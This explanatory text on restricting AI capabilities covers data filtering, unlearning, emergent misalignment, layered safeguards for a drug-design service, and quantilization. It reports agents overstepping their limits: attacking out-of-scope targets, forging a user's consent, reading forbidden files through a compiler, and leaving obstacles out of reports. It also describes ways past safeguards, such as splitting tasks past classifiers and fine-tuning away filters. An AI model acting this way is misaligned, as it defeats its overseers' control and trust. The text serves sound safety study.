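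The filtered models scored no better than chance on questions about hazardous biology when they couldn't see a list of possible answers. The researchers observed no decline on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. The hazard questions test proxies for dangerous knowledge, so a model that answers them can't necessarily help anyone build a weapon. The original multiple-choice test was also easy to game, since always choosing the longest of four answers scored 46%. The researchers therefore used subsets that excluded questions other models could answer by guesswork.

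They then tried to undo their own safeguard by fine-tuning the filtered models, which means training them further on chosen data. Anyone who downloads a model can do this. Safeguards added to a finished model have consistently failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject. They also withstood fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated Wikipedia articles, which quickly disabled *circuit breaking*, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful text.

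O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't very many, because someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a 10,000-step attack would cost less than $100 in computing time. They call this the price of reversing the filter, although O'Brien and colleagues present the same 10,000 steps as training that their models resisted. Computing power is a weak barrier in either case, and O'Brien and colleagues put more hope in the difficulty of finding good training text, since the documents and test questions they used cost over $200,000 to create.

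When a prompt included a passage that contained the answer, filtered models used it about as well as an unfiltered model did. A system that can search the web may therefore make up for much of what its training left out, so filtering works best together with restrictions on the system's tools. Circuit breaking helped by stopping models from using the passage, but no combination of defenses worked when a model was both fine-tuned and given the passage.

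Filtering seems to work for knowledge but much less well for attitudes. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise scientific facts because they come from a small share of documents, and a model that never sees those documents doesn't learn them. But a model needs no particular facts to be rude or to comply with a harmful request, and it may even need examples of bad behavior to recognize and avoid it.

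### Would a more capable model stay ignorant?

In 2025, Anthropic also tested filtering by training pairs of models from scratch, one with and one without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, O'Brien says the results are similar to his team's and hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI. A commenter there suggests that a model can't be very smart if filtering so easily keeps it from dangerous knowledge. Someone who knows a lot of chemistry and biology can work out much of what a censor removed, and a sufficiently capable model might too.

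If this were already happening, filtering should become less effective as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that it became more effective, though on models smaller than O'Brien's. Rathi and Radford tried to remove knowledge of medicine, a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, while preserving knowledge of biology. They filtered out individual medical words and phrases rather than whole documents. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

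Rathi and Radford's largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation. When they filtered whole documents instead, the factor was about 30. Both factors grew with model size. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. The models trained without medical words also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

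Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend in specialist biology models. They trained versions of ESM-2 on data that either included viral proteins or had them filtered out. As the unfiltered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, they got better at predicting the effects of mutations in both viral and non-viral proteins. The filtered models improved 99% as much on non-viral proteins but only 36% as much on viral ones. Most of the effect came from retroviruses, the family on which the unfiltered models had been strongest.

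Fine-tuning the filtered protein models on the missing proteins, however, restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing time, even at the largest size. The cost rose with model size, so Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. O'Brien and colleagues hope that good text will be scarce, but scarcity offers little protection here because most of the relevant protein data are public. Even without viral data, training the filtered model on measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original gap in predicting viral mutations, which lends some support to the forum commenter's objection.

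A newer approach puts a subject into a removable part of the model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes models with a core and separate topic modules. In one pair of sample stories, the character boards a spaceship when the topic module is attached and discovers a robot at home when the core is used alone. Maiwald and colleagues note a practical advantage of such designs: a single training process can yield a full model for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. They also report that the effect grew with model size in the same way for the modular models, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

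These results make it less likely that filtering stops working as soon as models get bigger. They can't show whether it works in systems that reason at length and look things up, because even the largest models tested were far smaller and less capable than the leading systems of 2026.

### Unlearning after training, and suppression during it

Unlearning starts with a trained model and two sets of text, one on the subject to remove and one on everything the developer wants to keep. One method, RMU, adjusts the model so that text on the unwanted subject produces meaningless internal activity, while other text produces the same activity as before. The resulting model answers questions on the unwanted subject badly.

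Unlearning usually leaves the knowledge in the model. O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier finding that fine-tuning tends to add a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leave the abilities in place. A little more training removes the wrapper, which explains why a few hundred steps can undo unlearning, and why training on unrelated text can too. Distillation may offer a way around the problem. O'Brien and colleagues cite small-scale work by Lee and co-authors, who used an unlearned model as the teacher for a new student. The student learns to copy the teacher's behavior without receiving the connections that still hold the old knowledge.

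Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, compared unlearning with several alternatives, including a new method of their own. For their method, they filtered medical documents out of the training data but set some aside. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the medical text, which made the model slightly worse at predicting it. They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one. The table gives their results for models with about a billion parameters. The last column shows how much the error on biology questions rose compared with the unfiltered model, so a lower number means less damage to a related subject.

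| Method | Medical text needed to undo it (tokens) | Increase in error on biology questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 100,000 | 0.44 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 150,000 | 1.13 |
| Filtering individual words | 230,000 | 1.01 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2,090,000 | 0.59 |

RMU added little protection and did the most damage to the model's knowledge of biology. Suppression during training multiplied the attacker's work by about 20 and hardly changed general ability. This factor grew with model size, from 3 in the smallest models. But the 2 million tokens an attacker would need are only about 0.01% of the model's original training text, so an attacker with a modest collection of medical articles could still succeed.

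In Glarou and Jaggi's study, 100,000 tokens undid plain filtering, whereas O'Brien's models resisted 305 million. The two studies used models of different sizes, covered different subjects, and measured recovery differently. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the next word of a medical article. A model may improve at this by picking up the vocabulary and style before it has learned many facts. A developer who claims that a filter is durable should therefore say which kind of recovery it prevents.

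### Narrow training can change behavior broadly

Many companies make a specialist model by fine-tuning a general one on a single task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) showed that this can change a model's behavior well beyond that task. They fine-tuned OpenAI's general model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security flaws, without mentioning the flaws. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics. On selected open-ended questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including some recommending that AI enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

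The researchers also trained a model on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That model didn't turn hostile, so the code alone can't have caused the first model's hostility. The original training plausibly strengthened a general tendency to harm the user, because this was the simplest pattern that fitted the examples.

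*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) later produced the same effect by fine-tuning models, some as small as half a billion parameters, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of extreme sports. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) traced the effect to internal patterns that resemble a villainous character, and found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse it.

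These experiments show that narrow training data don't guarantee a narrow change. A company that fine-tunes a general model for one job needs to test it on other jobs too, especially if the training examples contain errors or bad advice. But the experiments are a poor argument against specialist models in general. GPT-4o already had broad knowledge and could imitate many kinds of character, and fine-tuning changed which of these it drew on. A model trained only on protein sequences hasn't learned to express views about humanity, so similar fine-tuning couldn't bring them out. The results concern a model's behavior rather than its competence, so they don't contradict the finding that filtering can keep specific facts out of a model.

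### Specialists and misuse

Even a model competent in only one domain can do harm within it. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes a case much like the drug-design service. Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had a program that generated candidate medicines and penalized those it predicted to be toxic. While preparing a talk for a conference on the security implications of new chemistry and biology, they set it to favor toxicity instead. In less than six hours, it listed about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known chemical weapons.

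The researchers made none of the molecules, and the toxicity scores were predictions with all the weaknesses of a proxy objective. Someone would still have had to obtain the ingredients and synthesize the molecules. But the program could find them because it was good at predicting toxicity, which its job required. An intensity limit wouldn't have helped much either, since a search that stopped after the first hundred results would still have given a malicious user a hundred candidates.

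Narrow models can make misuse harder to control. Maiwald and colleagues note that specialist biology models are smaller than the leading general systems, which makes them easier to train, share and modify, and that developers typically release them for anyone to download. A company that offers a general model through its own website at least has a chance to refuse a request. Because filtering alone proved so easy to reverse, Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control who can use these models, or who can obtain the data needed to retrain them.

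## Restricting what a general model is allowed to do

A developer who can't remove an ability from a model can still restrict how the model uses it. If the drug-design service runs on a general-purpose language model, the operator can limit the model's tools, data and users, and set these limits differently for each customer. Some of these limits work regardless of what the model tries to do, but others depend on the model following its instructions, which several of the most capable models in 2026 didn't always do.

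### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a chemist looking for a new Alzheimer's drug asks the service for twenty molecules that block acetylcholinesterase, an enzyme that breaks down a signaling chemical in the brain. She also asks it to order the best three from a contract laboratory. Several Alzheimer's medicines block this enzyme, but so do nerve agents.

The service starts by checking her account. Her employer has proved its identity and explained its research, so she may ask about sensitive targets that are off limits to anonymous users with free accounts. A classifier, a separate program that sorts text by subject, then checks her request and can let it through, block it, or send it to a weaker model. The wording alone doesn't show whether she wants a medicine or a poison, so the operator might make the classifier more lenient with verified accounts.

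The language model now plans the work, but it can't carry out the plan by itself because it only produces text. A surrounding program looks for tool requests in that text and runs a request only if the tool is on an approved list. Here the approved tools are the molecule generator, the predictor, and a form for drafting orders. If the model tries to open a web page, the program returns an error.

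Each tool also follows *least privilege*, a long-standing principle of computer security that gives an account only the rights its job requires. The predictor can read this chemist's protein file but no other customer's, and it can write only to a single results folder. The service never receives the password for the laboratory's website, so it can't use or leak the password. The computer also has no internet connection, in case a flaw in one of the tools lets the model run other commands.

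At the end, a second classifier checks the twenty molecules before the chemist sees them. The order stays a draft until she signs in to the laboratory's website on her own computer and places it.

### Which limits need the model's cooperation

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, distinguish two ways of arguing that a system is safe because its capabilities are limited. A *control-based* claim relies on restrictions built around the model, such as blocking internet access or allowing only approved tools. An *intrinsic* claim relies on the model itself, which may lack certain knowledge, have no goals that outlast a session, or have learned to refuse. A refusal from a filter outside the model counts as control-based,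 even if the user sees the same message as when the model itself refuses.

An engineer can inspect a model's network connection or list of permissions directly. But nobody can yet tell with the same confidence whether a model will refuse a request by examining its billions of parameters, so a developer has to test refusals by trying hard to make them fail.

However, control-based limits don't always make an action impossible. A classifier, for example, is outside the model but can misread a request. Some intrinsic limits also don't depend on obedience, since a model that never learned any chemistry can't design a poison even if it tries. The table shows what each limit in the drug service depends on and includes two intrinsic limits that the operator could add.

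| Limit | Kind of claim | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| No internet connection | Control-based | The isolation has no gap that the model can exploit |
| List of approved tools | Control-based | Each tool does only what the operator expects |
| Access to one customer's files | Control-based | The administrator set the permissions correctly |
| Domain classifier | Control-based | The classifier recognizes dangerous requests |
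| Chemist places every order | Control-based | The model can't forge her approval, and she reads the order |
| Training data without toxicology | Intrinsic | The model can't relearn the subject or look it up |
| Instruction not to contact the laboratory | Intrinsic | The model obeys |

An approved tool can allow more than its name suggests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a test in which an outside partner confined the model to a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, but let it submit code to a compiler outside it. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to read files it wasn't supposed to see. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity because the model didn't hide what it did or alter anything outside the test.

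Approval can also fail. During Anthropic's internal use of Fable 5.1, a check required the user's explicit consent before a destructive operation. The model passed the check by quoting words the user had never written. Anthropic found such circumventions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and they served the user's task rather than a goal of the model's own. But the case shows why the chemist should place her order from her own computer, since the model could write any text that the service accepts as proof of her consent.

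### One model under two sets of safeguards

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic began selling one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, came out on September 1. Anthropic states that these two have identical weights; they differ only in their safeguards. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone but blocks certain work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these blocks for vetted individuals and organizations. At launch it was available only to certain organizations in the United States, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

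For cybersecurity, a probe, which is a small program that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and flags anything that seems related to the subject. A second language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block them. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked request instead. In Anthropic's tests of cyber capability, the classifiers triggered so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. For biology, the substitute is Claude Opus 5. The chemist's question about acetylcholinesterase might therefore get an answer from Opus 5 if she uses Fable, and from the newest model if her employer has joined Anthropic's verification program for the life sciences.

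One outside firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get around the cyber classifiers, without getting a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, its testers split a forbidden task into pieces that each looked harmless. Four of these sessions ended in a working attack after a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. A classifier that judges each conversation separately has trouble catching this because no single conversation reveals the purpose. Even so, a barrier that takes skilled people days to get around is an improvement. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported in December 2025 that government testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined, but that the time they needed had risen from minutes to several hours over successive models.

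Sending requests to a weaker model can also create problems. Anthropic tested whether hidden instructions in files and web pages could hijack Fable 5.1 during programming work. In the hardest version of the test, with one layer of protection switched off, the classifiers diverted about 64% of requests to Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through a diverted request, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The weaker models also answered some harmful requests that the stronger model would have refused, though perhaps less competently.

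A company can sell a model with limits on its use without building a narrower model. Anthropic trains one model, sells restricted access to the public, and gives fuller access to customers it has checked. It also offers the full model to more people for a narrow job. Any enterprise customer can use Claude Security, a product in which Mythos 5.1 scans a company's code for weaknesses and suggests repairs for a person to review. OpenAI has adopted a similar arrangement. The public version of its GPT-6 Astra reviews code for security problems but refuses more advanced requests, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*. Approved members of OpenAI's Daybreak program can use the model for authorized security testing, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*.

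Such a limit is commercially attractive because no one has to give up the ability permanently, but for the same reason it protects less than a competence limit would. Anthropic judges that the model behind both products could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, so a thief who copied the weights would get that ability without the classifiers. The limit is also easy to move. With version 5.1, Anthropic began letting all Fable users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which it considers more useful to defenders than to attackers. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers stop some harmless work, and each legitimate request they block gives the company a reason to relax the rules.

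### Agents that went beyond their assignment

Classifiers and access tiers mainly deal with people who might misuse a model. But an agent, a model that carries out long tasks with tools, can also exceed its permissions when nobody asks it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested this in simulations before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The testers gave models a security assignment and switched off the classifiers that would normally block attacks. Some models then carried out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack against targets outside the assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

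Clearer instructions didn't fully solve the problem. When AISI specified that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The experiment's main weakness is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them. AISI concluded only that similar behavior outside a simulation was possible.

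AISI had already seen real cases with other models. In 10 of 122 runs of one cyber evaluation, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. As the software developer Simon Willison pointed out, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' classifiers. Little besides the models' obedience kept them within the assignment. That was enough in most runs, but a failure rate of about one in twelve is too high for an operator who runs thousands of tasks.

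OpenAI's own results are more favorable to Astra. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one OpenAI test, Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also considers Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both sets of findings can be correct, since a model may learn to respect boundaries in familiar situations and still cross them in others. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings." An operator therefore can't rely on zero violations in one test when the drug service puts the model in a different situation.

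OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the company's explanation that the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI also applied its strongest safeguards yet. It had paused training of its most capable systems during the autumn, and it resumed only after cutting off their internet access, so that it relied less on the models' obedience.

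External controls can fail as well. In December, AISI published results from a simulated company network that it had built with security specialists and hardened against attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. The models were doing what the testers had asked, so the result measures their ability, not a tendency to disobey. The test also favored the attacker, because no security staff were watching, some standard protections were off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But a model this capable might still get through the ordinary network security that a drug service relies on to keep it out of the laboratory's systems. Leaving the laboratory's password off the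 computer is safer than storing it behind a login screen.

### Whether the task pushes a model out of bounds

An agent can leave its permitted scope simply because that helps it finish the job. IT Brief UK reports that AISI attributed unsanctioned behavior to the agent persistently pursuing the objective it had received. When Astra was released, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, similarly warned that a model can become very good at achieving a goal and still act against what the person intended (The Straits Times, *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*).

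A simple calculation shows how searching harder could make this more likely. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the approaches available to an agent would succeed by breaking its limits, and that the agent tries *n* approaches independently. The chance that it finds at least one of these is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If *p* is one in a thousand, ten attempts give a chance of about 1%, and a thousand attempts give about 63%. Suppose training teaches the agent to reject 99% of the forbidden approaches it thinks of. The risk over a thousand attempts then falls to 1%, but over a hundred thousand it is 63% again. Under these assumptions, an agent that rejects any fixed share of forbidden approaches below 100% is almost certain to use one if it searches long enough. Searches have become long. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on AISI's hardened network lasted 15.4 hours and used 73 million tokens.

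However, real attempts aren't independent. An agent that has firmly learned to leave other people's systems alone may reject every approach that would interfere with them, so extra attempts would add little risk. The calculation fits best when the agent is unsure where the boundary lies, or has learned in training that crossing it is rewarded.

Training sometimes teaches a model to get around its restrictions. Anthropic found that a small fraction of Mythos 5.1's training tasks showed a login screen but gave no password, which rewarded the model for guessing one. In a later test with new tasks of the same kind, the model tried to guess the login every time, and in about 20% of attempts it also tampered with the computing environment. Anthropic has also found that models sometimes look for holes in their sandbox when a task is impossible without leaving it. In both situations, the permitted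 actions can't produce a high score, so training that rewards high scores favors forbidden ones. A later section covers how a flawed reward changes a model during training.

The same could happen in the drug service. If the operator demands a predicted efficacy that no molecule from the approved generator can reach, the agent can succeed only by getting data or tools from elsewhere, or by altering the predictor. The operator can reduce the pressure to do this by accepting the best molecule found within an hour, or by giving full credit for an honest report that the target is out of reach. Both limit how hard the agent optimizes, which would make it easier for the agent to stay within its permissions.

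The evidence for this link is still indirect. AISI's comparison of Astra with Sol doesn't isolate the effect of optimization, because the models differ in knowledge, skill and training as well as in persistence. OpenAI's test, in which the more capable model stayed within its scope more often, suggests that training can at least partly offset that effect. A better experiment would give one model the same task with different time limits and different rewards for success, then count how often it left its scope.

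Even without that experiment, some limits in the drug service clearly depend more on intensity than others. An instruction not to contact the laboratory is the most vulnerable, since a single lapse in a long search can break it. Network isolation is more reliable, but a persistent agent has more time to find a flaw in it. If the operator never stored a password on the computer, the agent can't find it there however long it looks.

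## Stopping short of the best option: satisficing and quantilization

An agent that doesn't have to reach the highest possible score has less reason to leave its permitted scope. Designers can build this restraint into the rule the agent uses to choose among options. *Satisficing*, a term introduced by the economist Herbert Simon, means accepting an option that meets a set threshold instead of seeking the best one. A *quantilizer* picks at random from the highest-scoring fraction of a reference set, such as the actions people usually take. Satisficing is simpler, but quantilization puts a mathematical limit on harms that nobody thought to measure. The limit depends on how harmful the actions in the reference set are on average.

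### What a threshold leaves open

Let U(a) be the score that a system expects from option a, and let t be the threshold. A satisficer may choose any option for which

U(a) ≥ t.

This condition separates acceptable options from unacceptable ones, but another part of the program has to choose among the acceptable ones. Suppose the drug-design service accepts any molecule with a predicted efficacy of at least 0.8. If it starts with close relatives of known medicines and stops at the first one that qualifies, it will probably return something a chemist recognizes. If it searches ten billion molecules and returns the one with the highest score, it still satisfices, because that molecule also meets the threshold, but it has all the problems of a maximizer.

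It also matters whether the threshold applies to an average. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) describes a system with a target of nine paperclips, which can stop once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. A reader pointed out in the discussion that, under the same rule, the system could accept a gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, which yields ten on average but will almost certainly yield none.

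The reader suggested counting at most nine paperclips in any outcome before taking the average, which makes the gamble nearly worthless. But a system that maximizes this capped average would keep checking its nine paperclips, much as the broomstick kept pouring water.

### Whether a satisficer would become a maximizer

Armstrong's main argument concerns a system that can rewrite its own program. A maximizer always takes the option with the highest expected score, while a satisficer sometimes takes a lower one. So, in general,

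expected score with a maximizer in charge ≥ expected score with a satisficer in charge.

A satisficer that could reach its threshold through some complicated strategy could also reach it by rewriting itself as a maximizer that carries out the strategy. For a program that already improves itself, the rewrite may be easier. Armstrong concludes that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless designers find a very good way to ban such rewrites.

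A reader gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. The satisficer, which has a target of nine paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If it loses, it gets eight paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it nine and, if it refuses those, ten. A satisficer would accept the nine, so its average before the toss is 8.5, below its target. A maximizer would wait for the ten and average exactly nine.

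Another reader replied that the system needn't rewrite anything, because it could decide on a whole strategy before the toss, including refusing the nine paperclips. Even so, in this game the system behaves just like a maximizer. A satisficer still differs from a maximizer when several strategies meet the target, because it can then use its original rule to choose among them.

Some readers objected that a satisficer whose expected score is already above the threshold has no reason to change. Armstrong answered that a system in this position would never do anything, so a useful satisficer must sometimes be below its threshold. He also considered requiring the system to keep its expected score above the threshold in the future. Such a system might blind itself or switch itself off after succeeding, because its estimate could never fall without new information.

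Armstrong's argument shows that becoming a maximizer can be an acceptable option for a satisficer, and sometimes the only one. It doesn't show that a satisficer would usually choose it, because the threshold rule doesn't determine which acceptable option the satisficer picks. The argument is more worrying when applied to delegation, which another participant in the discussion raised. A satisficer might build a helper that gathers resources without limit and keeps working after the satisficer has stopped. A drug-design agent that can run code could do this without modifying itself, by starting an ordinary optimization program to reach its efficacy target and leaving it running.

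### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer in 2015 as a more exact form of satisficing. It needs a *base distribution*, a reference spread of options against which people can measure selection. According to MIRI, this might be a set of actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. A quantilizer then works in four steps:

1. The base distribution gives each option a a probability p(a).
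2. The system ranks the options by expected score.
3. It keeps options from the top of the ranking until their combined probability reaches a chosen fraction q.
4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to its base probability.

Each option that the system keeps has the probability

Q(a) = p(a) / q,

and every other option has probability zero. (An option on the boundary gets only part of its share.) If q is 1, the system just imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, the system approaches a maximizer restricted to options that the base distribution contains.

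The formula leads directly to a limit on harm. No option is more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution:

Q(a) ≤ p(a) / q.

Now let c(a) be the cost of option a, meaning any harm that the score leaves out, and suppose that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) gives

Q(a) × c(a) ≤ p(a) × c(a) / q.

Adding this up over all options gives the guarantee:

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution.

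The same inequality holds even if nobody knows what the cost is, so it covers wasted money, toxic side effects and harms that no one has imagined. With q = 0.1, the expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and with q = 0.01 it is at most 100 times.

For the drug-design service, the base distribution could be a generator that imitates the molecules medicinal chemists propose. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of its designs would be disastrous in patients, and that the service picks at random from the top 1%. To get the probability of a disaster, set the cost to 1 for disastrous designs and 0 for the rest. The chance of returning one is at most

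0.0001 / 0.01 = 1%.

The chance of disaster reaches 1% only if every disastrous molecule scores in the top 1%. If the score is unrelated to disaster, the chance stays at 1 in 10,000. The guarantee holds even when a flaw in the predictor pushes all the disastrous molecules to the top.

If 1 in 50 base designs is disastrous, the same calculation gives 0.02 / 0.01 = 2, or 200%. This bound is useless because no probability can exceed 100%. Disastrous designs are now common enough to fill the entire top 1%. The operator could lower the bound to 4% by choosing from the top half instead, but the molecules would then be much less impressive.

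### Why this rule is the best of its kind

Taylor also proved that no other rule gets a higher expected score while offering the same protection against every possible cost. If a rule gave some option more than 1/q times its original probability p(a), all the harm might lie in that option, and the expected cost would then exceed the limit. So no option can safely receive a probability above p(a)/q. The highest-scoring rule under this restriction gives the best option its full allowance, then the second best, and so on until no probability is left, which is how a quantilizer works.

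Designers might instead have a system maximize its score minus a penalty for unusual actions. Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) explains why this doesn't provide the same guarantee. Such a system still tends to choose a single option, and that option may do unlimited harm that the score doesn't capture. The quantilizer's guarantee therefore depends on its choosing at random.

The operator still has to choose q. If k is the average hidden cost in the base distribution, the guaranteed result is

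average score of the eligible options − k/q.

In the table, k is 1 and the scores are invented.

| q | Average score of eligible options | Largest possible hidden cost on average | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 80 | 10 | 70 |
| 0.01 | 90 | 100 | −10 |

Going from imitation to the top 10% is worth the added risk, but narrowing further to the top 1% isn't. If scores hardly rose toward the top of the ranking, imitation would offer the best guarantee.

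This reasoning applies when the score may hide serious harms but no enormous benefits. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) found that if hidden benefits have no limit but hidden harms do, either maximizing or imitating gives a better guarantee than quantilizing. If neither has a limit, only imitating gives any guarantee. In that case, people's ordinary actions may do reasonably well only because rare, enormous benefits make up for rare, enormous harms, and a quantilizer might lose the benefits while keeping the harms.

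### Returning the best of n samples

Many systems select outputs more simply, by drawing n samples from a generator and returning the one with the highest score. This is called *best-of-n* sampling, and it obeys the same kind of limit. The system can return option a only if a is among the samples, and the chance of that is at most n × p(a). The rest of the derivation is unchanged, so

expected cost under best-of-n ≤ n × expected cost under the base distribution.

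Best-of-100 thus has the same limit on risk as a quantilizer with q = 0.01, but it tends to return lower-ranked options. About 37% of the time, none of the 100 samples is in the top 1% of the base distribution. On average, the returned option is about 1% of the way down the ranking, compared with 0.5% for the quantilizer.

An operator can also build a quantilizer by sampling. The drug-design service could draw 10,000 molecules, keep the 100 with the highest scores and return one of these at random. On average, the sample contains 10,000 × p(a) copies of molecule a. Each copy that makes the top 100 has a 1 in 100 chance of being returned, so the chance of returning a is at most 100 × p(a), which satisfies the guarantee.

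Returning the top scorer from the same 10,000 molecules would use the same amount of computation but be much riskier. If 1 in 10,000 designs is disastrous, the chance of the service returning one could be as high as 63% instead of 1%. With ten billion samples, the upper bound on this chance is useful only if disasters are rarer than one in ten billion. An operator who needs a large search can still reduce the danger by choosing at random from a wider band of top scorers.

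### Many decisions in a row

The guarantee covers one decision, and it weakens quickly when a system makes many. A 1% risk of disaster at each of 100 independent steps gives about a 63% chance of at least one disaster. A request for twenty molecules, each chosen separately under the 1% limit, could return at least one disastrous design about 18% of the time.

These figures assume that each harm comes from a single step. Some harms need several steps together, such as ordering three chemicals that are harmless apart but dangerous when mixed. Each order can be up to 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution, so a particular sequence of k orders can be up to

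(1/q)ᵏ

times as likely. With q = 0.01, the factor for three orders is a million. If a chemist would place that combination of orders once in a billion times, the limit is 1 in 1,000. For five orders the factor is ten billion, and the limit is useless for a combination with the same base probability.

Even a very mild quantilizer can be steered into a rare sequence of choices. Suppose a system makes 20 choices between two equally common options and picks from the top half each time. It always takes the higher-scoring option, so it follows one sequence with certainty. Each choice looks ordinary and is only twice as likely as it would be for people choosing at random, but they would follow the whole sequence only about once in a million times.

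A designer can avoid this by ranking whole plans instead of single steps. With q = 0.01 for the plan, every sequence is at most 100 times as likely as under the base distribution, however long it is. But this leaves the system little room to improve on that distribution. If the factor of 100 is spread evenly over 100 steps, each step can be only about 1.05 times as likely as it was. An agent that writes millions of words in one task would almost entirely imitate the base distribution.

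*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* takes a middle course for Markov decision processes, a standard model in which a system moves step by step between a limited number of states. It assumes that the hidden harms of separate decisions are independent, which allows an efficient algorithm for choosing a policy, a rule for what to do in each state. This makes long tasks manageable when harms add up. The assumption fails for the three chemicals, where the danger comes from combining them.

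### Finding a base distribution to trust

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on how agents can reason about a world that contains them, explains the appeal of quantilization with a heap of apples. If a large heap contains one rotten apple, a random apple is very likely safe, even though nobody has checked it. The discussion above takes the base distribution as given, but the essay asks where trusted distributions come from and how anyone would estimate their error. It also cautions that raising the acceptable level of risk will seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning.

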